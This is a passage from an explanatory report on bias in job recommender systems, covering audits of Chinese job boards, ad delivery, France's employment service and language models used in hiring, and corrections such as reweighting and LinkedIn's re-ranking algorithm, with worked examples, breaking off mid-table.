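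## What have audits of other job recommenders found?

Researchers have audited ordinary job boards without access to users' private job lists by creating fictitious worker profiles. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created 2,240 of these profiles on China's four largest job boards and recorded the jobs each board recommended. Together, the boards have more than 100 million active job seekers a month.

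### Matched profiles on four Chinese job boards

Each pair of profiles consisted of a man and a woman with the same education, experience, current job and city, who wanted the same kind of work. They differed only in name and declared gender, which the boards require. The pairs covered 35 job types on each board, from administrative assistant to sales director, including mostly female, mostly male and mixed occupations. Each job type had a younger and an older pair in each of four cities, for a total of 280 pairs per board.

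Between July 2020 and April 2021, the boards made 177,320 recommendations to these profiles. Men and women mostly saw the same ads. Of the jobs on a worker's list, 87.6% also appeared on the other list in the pair.

| Jobs shown to men, against jobs shown to women | Only the jobs that one of the pair saw | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Posted pay | 1.5% higher | 0.2% higher |
| Experience required | 7.2% more | 0.9% more |
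| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations less | 0.07 less |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations more | 0.02 more |

The last column is the middle column multiplied by 0.124, because the shared jobs have no gap. To measure gendered wording, Zhang and Kuhn took the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads. They counted how many of four outside sources (published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT) classed each one as typically male or female, then added up the scores in each ad. Ads that only women saw were more likely to mention patience, maternity leave, regular hours and physical appearance, while those that only men saw were more likely to mention leadership, night work, pressure and company stock.

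These gaps are small partly because of the audit's design. Both members of a pair asked for the same narrow occupation, so the audit could detect steering within software engineering but not from software engineering into administration. The pairs also had identical histories, so the audit did not test how a recommender treats proxies such as career breaks.

### What the first list reveals, and what later lists add

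When a worker has just joined, a job board has no data on what she clicks on or how recruiters react to her. Zhang and Kuhn collected the first list of recommendations immediately after publishing each pair of profiles, so those recommendations had to be based on what the profiles contained. The software might have compared each profile with job ads, or recommended jobs associated with similar workers. Either way, it had to use gender to produce a systematic gap between two profiles that were otherwise identical.

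The boards could have inferred gender from the name. Zhang and Kuhn think this unlikely, because the boards already had a reliable gender field and Chinese rules did not explicitly prohibit using it in matching.

The gap also has to be systematic, because two identical profiles can get different ads by chance, for example when a board spreads popular vacancies across applicants. Chance would not explain a pattern in which the man repeatedly gets the jobs that ask for more experience.

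Most of the bias was already in the first list. Among the jobs that only one of the pair saw, the gaps in experience, firm size and wording were about as large as their averages across the whole experiment. The pay gap was about three quarters of its average and not statistically significant.

The profiles were then left inactive for two weeks, while recruiters could find and open them. When the profiles were logged in again, the share of jobs shown to only one profile in a pair had risen from 9.7% to 12.2%. This share was higher for pairs that recruiters had viewed more often. Recruiters' reactions were the main new information, so they probably changed the lists. Pairs in occupations with many vacancies might get both more views and more varied lists, but Zhang and Kuhn's checks suggest that this doesn't explain the whole pattern.

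Next, each profile applied to the top ten jobs on its list, refreshed the page and recorded the ten jobs that appeared. It did this three times, two weeks apart. By the end, 17.6% of the jobs appeared for only one profile in a pair, and the gap in stereotypically female wording had grown from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations. The gaps in pay, education, experience, firm size and male wording showed no significant trend.

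This is a rare test of a feedback loop in live recommenders, and it only partly supports the idea that gaps grow. The lists came to differ more in the kind of work they described, but not measurably more in pay. The cause of the growth is also uncertain, because none of the gaps in job characteristics grew significantly when Zhang and Kuhn compared only lists collected seconds apart, before and after a batch of applications. The experiment was also short, and its fictitious workers applied to whatever was at the top of their lists. A real woman who ignored the stereotyped suggestions might get less stereotyped ones later.

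One defence of the boards is that the profiles didn't state a preference about working hours, so the software in effect used gender to guess who wanted flexible ones. A correct guess saves a worker time, but a wrong one hides suitable jobs from her. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards ask workers what they want, which would make much of the guessing unnecessary.

### Job ads on social networks

An employer who buys a job ad on a social network chooses an audience, and the network's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. Zhang and Kuhn point to two main audits of this process: *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), by Ali and colleagues, which examined Facebook, and *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), by Imana and colleagues. In such audits, researchers buy job ads and learn who saw them from the network's statistics for advertisers,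 or by supplying an audience whose make-up they already know. The software can favour one group when delivering an ad even if the advertiser didn't request it.

A job ad may reach more men than women because more men are qualified for the job, so a skewed audience doesn't by itself prove bias. Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications by comparing ads for jobs that need similar skills, such as selling cars and selling jewellery. Suppose an advertiser chooses the same audience for both ads, but women make up 30% of the people who see the car ad and 70% of those who see the jewellery ad. A shortage of women with sales skills can't explain the difference, since it would affect both ads.

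The comparison can't show why the software treated the two ads differently. The software may have learned that women click on jewellery jobs more often, or it may have applied a pattern from other products to job ads. Zhang and Kuhn also note that these researchers have little control over the qualifications of the individuals who see an ad. Their own study controls for qualifications by using matched profiles, but the profiles are fictitious.

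Employers can add to the skew even when they don't target ads by gender. He and colleagues cite research in which some groups were over-represented in job ad pictures, an imbalance that ad delivery software could then amplify.

### France's public employment service

Researchers with inside access can study real job seekers instead of invented ones. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) audited a system developed with the French public employment service. The researchers trained it on 241,715 hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region without giving it anyone's gender, but its top recommendations still differed between women and men.

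| Women's top recommendation, against men's | All job seekers | Comparable job seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2.3% lower | 0.4% lower |
| Weekly hours | 2.9 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
| Permanent contract | 4.0 points less often | 1.4 points less often |
| Occupation where under 20% of job seekers are women | 41 points less often | 3.3 points less often |
| Distance from home | 0.5 km nearer | 0.4 km farther |

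The last column adjusts for qualifications and for what people said they wanted, including occupation, pay, hours and area. Most of the gap in the middle column therefore comes from men and women having different qualifications and asking for different jobs. The rest must come from other information, such as work history, number of children or the text of a CV.

To make the adjustment, Bied and colleagues dropped about a third of the sample. These people's search criteria and qualifications almost gave away their gender, so there was hardly anyone of the other gender to compare them with. The adjusted figures are therefore of little use for judging the most segregated occupations. The adjustment also treats people's requests as their preferences, although a woman may ask for part-time work only because she can't find childcare.

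The adjusted pay gap of 0.4% is small, like the 0.2% gap on the Chinese boards, where the profiles also listed the same desired jobs. The two audits measured different things, a single top recommendation in one and whole lists in the other. But together they suggest that a recommender's largest gaps may come from how it handles real differences between people, which a matched-profile audit removes.

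Bied and colleagues then compared the recommendations with the jobs people actually got, and found that the system reproduced part of the existing inequality but did not add to it. Among comparable job seekers who found work, women were 14 points less likely than men to be in a male-dominated occupation, while the gap in the recommendations was 6 points. The pay gap was 1.0% in real hires and 0.5% in the recommendations, but the difference between the two was not significant.

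Hires also reflect employers' prejudice, so not adding to the inequality in them is a low standard. Bied and colleagues therefore also compared the recommendations with the jobs people had applied for, which are closer to what they wanted. Again, the recommendations were no more divided by gender on pay than the applications were, and they were less divided on occupation.

Distance is an exception to this reassuring result. Women applied for jobs about 4.3 km nearer home than comparable men did, but the system recommended jobs to them that were 0.5 km farther away. Its suggestions also fitted women's stated criteria slightly less well than men's. Recommendations can therefore be less stereotyped but also less useful. The system did better for women at recommending the job a person eventually got, which was among its top 20 recommendations for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men.

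The employment service was not using this system to advise job seekers, so the audit can't show how people would have responded to it. Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, also had inside access, using 900,000 résumés and 12 million vacancies. Without a correction for bias, their recommender showed women jobs with significantly lower salaries than it showed men.

### Language models and the laid-off friend

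Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recommend jobs without any training on a platform's records. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah and colleagues, 2023), an early audit, asked the model behind ChatGPT at the time and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs for a friend who had just lost a job in the United States. The audit varied the friend's pronouns and the country the friend might have to return to. It repeated each of three wordings 50 times for 20 nationalities.

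Both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often to women and trades such as plumbing more often to men. The differences were larger with ChatGPT. In two of the three wordings, its chance of suggesting driving, warehouse or delivery work differed by more than 20 percentage points between men and women.

Nationality made a bigger difference. In two of the three wordings, ChatGPT suggested software and engineering jobs in more than 90% of its answers for every nationality except Mexican. For Mexicans, the figure was below 15% in all three wordings. The median salary of the suggested jobs was $30,000 for Mexican men and at least $87,000 for men of every other nationality.

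But ChatGPT also suggested low-paid jobs when the question named no country, with a median of $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. Most nationalities raised the suggested pay well above this baseline, while Mexican nationality left it near the baseline. This may be because a friend who must leave the United States unless they find a job sounds like a skilled worker on a visa, except when the country is Mexico. That would still be a stereotype, but the size of the gap would then depend heavily on the question's wording. The question also didn't mention the friend's skills, information a platform would normally have.

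### Do newer models favour women?

Later audits gave the models complete résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on real US job ads. Each model received one ad and one applicant at a time and had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The applicants were paired, and the two in each pair differed only in a name that suggested their race or gender.

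GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. Models released from 2024 onwards had either no significant gap or one in the opposite direction. A small Llama model had the largest reversed gap by race, 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest by gender, 5.8 points in favour of women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

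Gao and colleagues think that changes in how companies adjust models after initial training may explain the reversal. That fits the pattern, but the comparison includes only one earlier model. Yes-or-no answers also hide small differences in how strongly a model favours each applicant, which could decide who gets onto a shortlist of ten.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found little or no bias in how four models assessed résumés when the researchers changed names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

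Other audits still find the older pattern. *Who Gets the Callback?*, by Rochana Chaturvedi and Sugat Chaturvedi, used 332,044 job ads from an Indian government portal to test six fairly small open-source models (The Register, 2025). For each job, the models had to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Most of them systematically recommended women for lower-paid jobs, according to *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men*, another news article about the study. Counting how often each gender is chosen could miss this, because women could be chosen half the time but mostly for the lower-paid jobs.

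The wording of a job ad can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Ads that stressed qualities like assertiveness lowered the scores of female candidates, while ads with more cooperative language partly reversed the effect. Wording that subtly signalled exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The bias came mainly from labels stating the candidate's group, which a real profile would rarely contain, so the effects on a platform might be smaller.

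### More interviews but lower pay

The direction of the bias also depends on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into male and female versions for six racial and ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, most of them several years old, estimated a salary and suggested ten jobs for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

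Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The job lists, which most resemble a recommender's output, leaned only slightly more towards management for men. With GPT-4o-mini, the top-five job lists for the male and female versions of a résumé shared an average of two or three titles. But the model can give different answers to the same question, so gender may not explain all of the difference.

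The women's and men's versions of the résumés differed in descriptive words as well as in names, titles and pronouns. The women's versions used words such as "empathetic" and the men's used words such as "decisive", to imitate how people often describe women and men. A smaller test varied the descriptive words separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. A platform that hid names would therefore leave part of this gap in place.

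Newer models also recommend higher pay for men. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four of these models what salary a candidate should aim for in a negotiation, and all four suggested a higher target for men than for women.

| Audit | What the model decided | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to interview | 2023 model favoured men by 1.9 points; later models ranged from no significant gap to 5.8 points in favour of women |
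| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Keita and colleagues | Ten suitable jobs | Slightly more management jobs for men |
| Born and colleagues | Salary to ask for | $1,594 to $15,915 higher for men |

Three models appear in both the first and last rows. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gender gap in choosing people for interview but advised men to ask for more money than women. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women for interview but advised men to ask for more. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same combination as Llama's in a single experiment: models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them.

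The advice also resembled the Chinese job lists. In Born and colleagues' study, models gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to stock options and relocation support for men. Salary advice differs from job matching, but a platform could use one model to both draw up a shortlist and suggest a rate. An audit of only the shortlist might then find an advantage for women and miss the lower rate suggested to them.

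### What carries over to crowd work?

The Chinese boards' clearest fault was using declared gender, which may be the fault least likely to recur on crowd work platforms. Those boards had a compulsory gender field and no explicit ban on using it in matching, while Taskrabbit and Fiverr did not publish workers' gender. The French system is a better guide to platforms that have no gender field or cannot legally use one, because it produced gaps without being given anyone's gender. Freelance profiles also include photos, reviews and self-descriptions, which give software more information than the bare Chinese profiles did.

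Crowd workers also return to the recommender much more often. Each profile in the Chinese audit sent 30 applications, while the Mechanical Turk workers who installed the pay-tracking plug-in did nearly 900 tasks each on average. The audit's strongest evidence is about a new worker's first list, which would therefore matter only briefly on a microtask platform. Later recommendations could depend mostly on past tasks and clients' reactions, for which the audit's evidence is weaker.

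The job boards and the French system recommended jobs to workers rather than workers to clients. On one of the Chinese boards, 82% of the résumés that recruiters downloaded in 2018 came from applications. If most freelance work came from clients' searches, equal job lists would do little to protect women from an unequal ranking of workers in those searches. The language model audits of interview decisions are closer to clients' searches, but they tested models without a platform's filters or work records.

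Someone who takes a salaried job because of a poor recommendation may earn less for years, while a crowd worker who takes a bad microtask may lose a few cents and choose again two minutes later. The harm to crowd workers depends on whether those small losses add up.

If every task pays a woman 0.2% less, she earns 0.2% less overall, no matter how many tasks she does. Workers in the Eurofound survey earned an average of €20,000 a year from platforms, so that gap would be €40 a year. Even if all her work came from the part of the list that men didn't see, the 1.5% gap there would cost her about €300 a year.

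The gap grows only if each recommendation makes the next one worse. Suppose the platform bases its next offer on the pay of the last job, and each offer again falls 0.2% further behind what a man would get. After 100 jobs, she would earn 18% less per job:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.18

The pay gap on the Chinese boards did not follow this pattern, at least over six weeks. Born and colleagues warn that a small difference in starting salary can compound over time through percentage raises, but they add that it would take long-term evidence to establish such effects. A 5% raise for everyone would widen the gap in euros but not as a percentage.

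A small gap in the number of jobs could matter more than a small gap in pay per job, because a worker who misses a job also misses the review. The Chinese audit could not measure this effect because its fictitious workers did no work and so earned no ratings.

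## How well do technical corrections work?

A platform that finds a gap between groups can try to correct it by adjusting the training records, the training process, clients' ratings or the finished list. Researchers have tested most of these corrections only in simulations or on stored records. The main exception is re-ranking the finished list, which the professional network LinkedIn has tested on live searches.

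### Repairing the data or the training

Reweighting keeps every record but makes some count for more than others. In the earlier example, clients made 120 hires from 600 views of group A, but only 64 from 400 views of the equally good group B. If clients had hired both groups at the overall rate of 18.4%, they would have made 73.6 hires from B. The platform gives each kind of record a weight:

weight = expected number of such records / actual number

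A hire from B then counts as 73.6/64, or 1.15 hires, and a hire from A as 0.92. With similar weights for the times clients didn't hire, both groups have the same hire rate, so the weighted data gives the model no basis for ranking A first.

The reweighting works here because the two groups are equally skilled. If group B's lower rate came from a real difference in skill, the same weights would hide that difference. Equalizing the rates also doesn't make individual labels correct. In the résumé experiment described earlier, models trained on equalized callback rates still made more mistakes against one age group.

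Rus and colleagues tried to remove gender from the text of CVs and job ads. They first replaced words like "she" and "woman" with neutral ones, but a model could still guess people's gender almost as well (its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.93). The yearly pay gap between the jobs matched to women and to men grew from about €1,680 to €1,900.

They then added a fairness term to the training. One network turns each text into a list of numbers, a second uses the numbers to predict which industries interest the person, and a third uses them to guess gender. The first network is trained to help the second and mislead the third, so in effect it minimizes:

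error in predicting industries − β × error in guessing gender

The method tries to hide gender, and a higher β puts more weight on doing so. It cut the pay gap to €180, which was no longer statistically significant, but the system correctly identified only 21% of the industries people were interested in, down from 37%. Gender also remained fairly easy to guess, with an AUC of 0.82. Rus and colleagues did not show the recommendations to job seekers, so it is unknown whether women would have wanted the better-paid jobs.

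### Correcting ratings

A platform can also adjust ratings after clients leave them. Smit and Santos describe a method that changes workers' average ratings as little as possible while keeping the correlation between rating and group below a set limit. On the home-services platform, where white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72, a crude version of this method would add 0.07 stars to every non-white worker's average.

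The limit is hard to choose because a platform doesn't know how much of the gap comes from prejudice. Too strong a correction discards real information about quality. A uniform correction also gives the same 0.07 to a worker who met no prejudiced clients and to one who met several. Replacing stars with thumbs, as that platform did, doesn't require estimating the effect of prejudice.

Another approach is to prompt clients to be fair as they write reviews. *Reputation Agent* (2020) tested software that does this. People tended to write fairer reviews when the prompts came with only a text box, but wrote more unfair ones when they also had to give a numerical rating, as on Uber and Upwork. Those ratings didn't separate the worker's performance from things the worker couldn't control. This is a serious weakness, because numbers are much easier to use in a ranking than text.

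### LinkedIn's re-ranking, step by step

Re-ranking changes the order of a model's results without changing the model. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn did this in Recruiter, its tool for companies looking for candidates. They preferred re-ranking because it works with any model and is easy to add to an existing system. It also comes after all other filters, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company.

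The software first sets a target share, p, for each group. LinkedIn used each gender's share of the people who met the search criteria. Among the first k places on the list, each group's count should then stay within these limits:

p × k, rounded down ≤ group's count ≤ p × k, rounded up

The algorithm, called DetGreedy, fills the list from the top:

1. Work out every group's minimum and maximum for the first k places.
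2. If any group is below its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are below theirs.
3. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.
4. Move to the next place and repeat.

Suppose the targets are 60% for A and 40% for B and, because of clients' prejudice, every worker in A has a score of 0.20 and every worker in B has a score of 0.16.

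| Place | Minimum for A and B | Already placed from A and B | Next worker | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | A | Higher score |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | A | Higher score |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 | B | B is below its minimum |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | A | Higher score |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 1 | B | B is below its minimum |
| 6 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | A | Higher score |
| 7 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | A | Higher score |
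| 8 | 4 and 3 | 5 and 2 | B | B is below its minimum |
| 9 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | A | Higher score |
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 3 | B | B is below its minimum |

B gets four of the ten places, compared with none when the software sorts by score. But each worker from B appears as late as the rule allows, so B gets only 33% of the exposure for its 40% of the places, using the earlier attention weights.

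The target is also based only on people who meet the search criteria. If a filter unfairly removes half of the women, the target for women falls too, and the final list can still meet it perfectly.

DetGreedy always meets its minimums when there are two or three groups, but it can fail with four or more, and combining two genders with two age bands makes four. Geyik and colleagues offer another version that can rearrange candidates it has already placed, and they prove that it always meets the minimums. In their simulations, however, DetGreedy was significantly better at keeping high-scoring candidates near the top.

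### LinkedIn's results, and an outside audit

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom got re-ranked lists. The share of searches that met the minimum for both genders at every position in the ranking rose from 33% to 95%. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all Recruiter users. Geyik and colleagues don't report whether women received more messages or more jobs.

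For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the search without LinkedIn's help, mostly in early 2025. They collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches and inferred gender mainly from first names. In the searches where they could see almost all the candidates, women were usually under-represented in the top 25, but the gap had nearly disappeared by about the 75th place. When they repeated searches on later days, women dropped out of the top 50 more often than men.

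Rounding explains part of the gap, as it keeps B out of the first two places in the worked example. But the auditors found a significantly larger gap in the first 100 places than LinkedIn reported. Women were still under-represented near the top after the auditors subtracted the part of the gap that no ordering could have avoided.

The audit doesn't prove that DetGreedy failed, because LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. The auditors also used a cheaper version of Recruiter, which shows only people within three connections of the account holder. Still, the audit is a reason not to assume that the 2018 results describe the lists recruiters see today.

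### Do clients choose the workers a fair ranking moves up?

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether re-ranking changes whom people choose. They used three lists of ten workers from Taskrabbit, each with seven men and three women. They picked lists where most of the women were in the bottom half so that a fair ranking would have something to correct.

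The researchers then recruited 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk to act as clients. Each participant ranked their top four workers for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. Participants saw each worker's name, completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability, but not the price. All the names were typical of white Americans, to keep race from affecting the results.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to Taskrabbit's order, a random order or a fair order made with DetGreedy. They also shuffled which list went with which job, so that differences between jobs would not simply reflect differences between the workers listed. Women made up 30% of every list.

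| Job | Women's share | Taskrabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | First choices | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving assistance | All four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First choices | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First choices | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

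Fair ranking helped women in all three jobs, mostly by leading more participants to choose them first. This matters because many real clients hire only one person. But the random order alone produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from dropping Taskrabbit's order.

Participants' own gender bias limited the effect of fair ranking. They were less likely to choose women for moving than for event staffing, even after the researchers adjusted for the workers' records and positions in the ranking. Fair ranking raised women's share of first choices most for moving, where it had been lowest, but women's share of all four choices was still lower for moving than for the other two jobs.

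The researchers also swapped the genders, so that each list had seven women and three men, and fair ranking helped the men too. For event staffing and shopping, participants chose men in the minority less often than they had chosen women in the minority, but for moving they chose the men more often.

The workers' records also seemed to matter. On the list where men and women had similar records, fair ranking raised women's share of all four choices by 5 to 10 points. On the list where women had better records than men, participants already chose women often, and fair ranking changed their share by between -2 and +4 points. These comparisons were exploratory, and not every statistical test confirmed that the effect of fair ranking differed between lists or jobs.

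The study may also have tested a stronger correction than it describes. Sühr and colleagues set the women's target at 42%, which under LinkedIn's rule would put the three women in 3rd, 5th and 8th place, but the published order has them in 2nd, 4th and 6th. The rule produces that order if the women's target is 58%, so the researchers may have swapped the men's and women's targets by mistake.

The study may understate the effect of rank, because participants saw all ten workers on one screen, whereas a client on a real platform may never reach the second page.

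### Why equal exposure need not bring equal hiring

A ranking affects how often clients see a worker, but not how often they hire her once they have seen her. In the example, a worker from B with the same exposure as an equally good worker from A would still get 20% fewer jobs. To get as many jobs, she would need 25% more exposure. Group B would then need 45% of all views, although it has 40% of the good workers. The platform would also have to know how prejudiced its clients are, and the right amount of extra exposure could differ for every kind of job.

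*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how much exposure helps workers in a large online labour market. Workers bid for one of the top three places in a client's list of applicants. The platform randomly chose which clients saw the reordered list, and did not tell some of them that anyone had paid. The higher position alone raised a worker's chance of being hired by 32.5%.

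Workers who moved up got more interviews, but they weren't more likely to be hired once a client interviewed them. Re-ranking could therefore help workers whom clients overlook, but may do little against prejudice in the final decision. The total number of hires didn't detectably change, so the workers who moved up gained jobs at the expense of others. Fair re-ranking would probably redistribute jobs in the same way.

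### Giving unproven workers a chance

Exploration means showing clients some workers the platform knows little about, in order to learn how good they are. The uncertainty-based model that Li and colleagues tested works this way:

ranking score = predicted chance of a hire + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose the bonus is 0.2/√n, where n is the number of times clients have seen the worker. An established worker with 400 views and a predicted chance of 0.20 has a ranking score of 0.21. A newcomer with four views and a predicted chance of 0.16 has a score of 0.26, so she ranks first. She loses that lead once she has 16 views if her predicted chance stays at 0.16, but keeps it for longer if her predicted chance rises to 0.20.

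Exploration corrects a lack of information but not clients' prejudice. If clients hire a worker 16% of the time because of prejudice against her group, more views only make the model's 16% estimate more precise.

In the hiring experiment described earlier, Pallais paid for the workers' first jobs herself. But if a platform recommends untested workers to learn how well they perform, its clients bear the risk of a bad hire.

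*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that gives recruiters some control over this risk. Alongside the main list, they see a second list of candidates the software is unsure about, and they can choose how many it includes. Recruiters who don't want to take a risk can set the number low, so the prototype may help newcomers least with the clients most reluctant to try them.

### Counting clients' interests too

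Two-sided fairness means fairness to clients as well as workers. A platform could give B 40% of the exposure by showing 40% of its clients only workers from B and the rest only workers from A. Clients shown only workers from B would make an average of 1.6 hires from a list of ten, and the others would average 2. If every client got a mixed list instead, each would average 1.84 hires. Workers get the same exposure either way, but only the mixed lists treat clients equally.

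*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) describes a method by Wang and Joachims that optimizes fairness both to the users of a search tool and to the people or jobs in its results. Fairness to users, such as job seekers, can mean that women and men get equally useful results, while fairness to the people or jobs listed usually means a fair share of exposure.

When both sides choose, as on a dating site or a freelance platform, one possible fairness standard is envy-freeness up to one match. This means that nobody would prefer another person's set of matches to their own if one match were removed from the other person's set. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) cites a proof that a complete matching can always meet this standard for both sides if everyone on each side ranks the other side in the same order. Clients and workers disagree about who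 is best, so the proof doesn't cover most platforms.

Spreading recommendations across more jobs can sometimes help both workers and employers. For *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), Sekiya, Otani and colleagues worked with Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts. Workers there save jobs they like and get a notification when an employer posts a shift. Timee's software had tended to recommend popular jobs that rarely had openings. The new version limited how often it recommended each job, based on recent postings and unfilled shifts.

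In simulations, the share of active job seekers who found work on a given day rose from 57.6% to 70.0%. In a live test in early 2026, matches rose in one Japanese prefecture compared with a neighbouring one. The test covered only two prefectures, so local events could explain part of the difference. The study shows that a platform can spread exposure without losing matches, but it didn't compare groups of workers, so it doesn't show that this closes a gap by gender or race.

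*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports another live test, a four-week experiment in which a job-matching platform gave more exposure to users who seemed likely to leave. The researchers found no evidence that this made more companies leave, but they note that this doesn't make the policy fair. Some users with better match scores may have lost exposure.

### When a fair team is hard to find

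Some clients need a team, which is harder to balance between groups than a list of workers. *Algorithms for Fair Team Formation in Online Labour Marketplaces* (Barnabò, Leonardi and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem as finding the cheapest team that has every skill the job needs and equal numbers of workers from two groups.

They prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a team within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large case. This is because it can be hard even to tell whether a balanced team exists. Suppose only workers in A have the required skills, and B has exactly five workers. A balanced team can then include at most five people from A, so the software has to work out whether any five people in A cover all the skills, which is already hard when there are many workers and skills.

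The proof concerns the worst case, and real jobs are often easier. Barnabò and colleagues tested four algorithms on 600 different jobs and 1,211 workers from Freelancer.com. The average job needed about three skills. The algorithms' teams typically cost about twice a theoretical minimum, though a few cost up to eight times that minimum. Even the cheapest balanced team may cost more than the minimum, so the algorithms could be closer to the lowest possible cost than these figures suggest.

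The minimum already includes the requirement for balance, so the results don't show how much more a client would pay for a balanced team. The researchers also divided the workers into two groups at random. On a real platform, the cost could be higher if most people with a certain skill belonged to one group.

### What if the platform doesn't know who belongs to which group?

DetGreedy needs to know each candidate's group, and platforms often don't have that information. According to Behzad and colleagues, only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates the probability that a member belongs to each group, combines these estimates to measure gaps between groups, and immediately discards the individual ones. This protects privacy and is enough for an audit, but not for re-ranking, which requires information about each person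 on the list.

A platform could guess workers' groups from their names, but even a few wrong guesses can undo the correction. Suppose the guesses are right for 95% of the workers in each group. The software then labels 15 of the 300 workers in A as B. Clients still favour these 15 workers, who therefore keep their score of 0.20 and rank above everyone who is really from B. They take the first 15 places reserved for B, and the first worker who is really from B appears in 40th place instead of 3rd.

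Scores on a real platform would vary within each group, so the effect would be weaker but in the same direction. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) proposes an algorithm that allows for uncertain labels. The paper proves a guarantee on how fair and useful the algorithm's rankings will be, and proves that no other method can do much better. But the guarantee depends on a good estimate of how uncertain the labels are.

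### Could the correction itself be unlawful?

A ranking that treats people differently by gender or race may count as discrimination, even if it is meant to help a disadvantaged group. Li and colleagues note that reserving interview places by race or gender often faces legal challenges.

A platform can avoid part of this problem with corrections that don't use group labels. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from their exploration model, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the company's recruiters had. The version that included this information also chose better candidates than a standard model with quotas for each group. But exploration favours people with the least evidence behind their scores, so it wouldn't help an established group of workers whose long records contain biased ratings.

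### Does fairness make rankings less accurate?

Some corrections reduce performance much more than others. LinkedIn found no significant change in messages, while the fairness term that Rus and colleagues added nearly halved the share of suitable industries their system found. Li and colleagues' exploration model had a somewhat lower estimated hire rate than the standard model, but a much higher one than the company's recruiters. So a correction can be less accurate than the best model and still be better than what a company does now.

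Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may not be real, because a model trained and tested on prejudiced decisions scores lower when it stops copying them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) examined software that ranks candidates from experts' comparisons of two CVs at a time. The researchers knew the candidates' true order, so they could measure accuracy against that instead of the experts' opinions. One fairness-aware method reduced bias and produced a ranking closer to the true order. Re-ranking the results could improve overall accuracy further, but it reduced accuracy within groups.

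A real platform has no true ranking to compare its lists with. It could instead show re-ranked lists to a random half of its clients, as LinkedIn did with recruiters, and compare how many jobs in each half ended without a dispute or led to another hire. Prejudice can affect these outcomes too, but they would measure the quality of the matches better than a count of messages does.

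## What does the law require, and what can a worker prove?

A platform can compare a re-ranked list with its usual one because it holds the data on both. A worker who suspects she is losing jobs because of a ranking has almost none of that data. She knows she is getting fewer invitations, but she can't see who got them instead, how the software ranked everyone, or how many clients were looking for workers.

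Suppose a translator gets 12 invitations in March and 6 in April. The number depends on three things:

invitations = searches in her field × share of searches that show her × share of those clients who invite her

| Month and possible cause | Searches | Share that show her | Share who invite her | Invitations |
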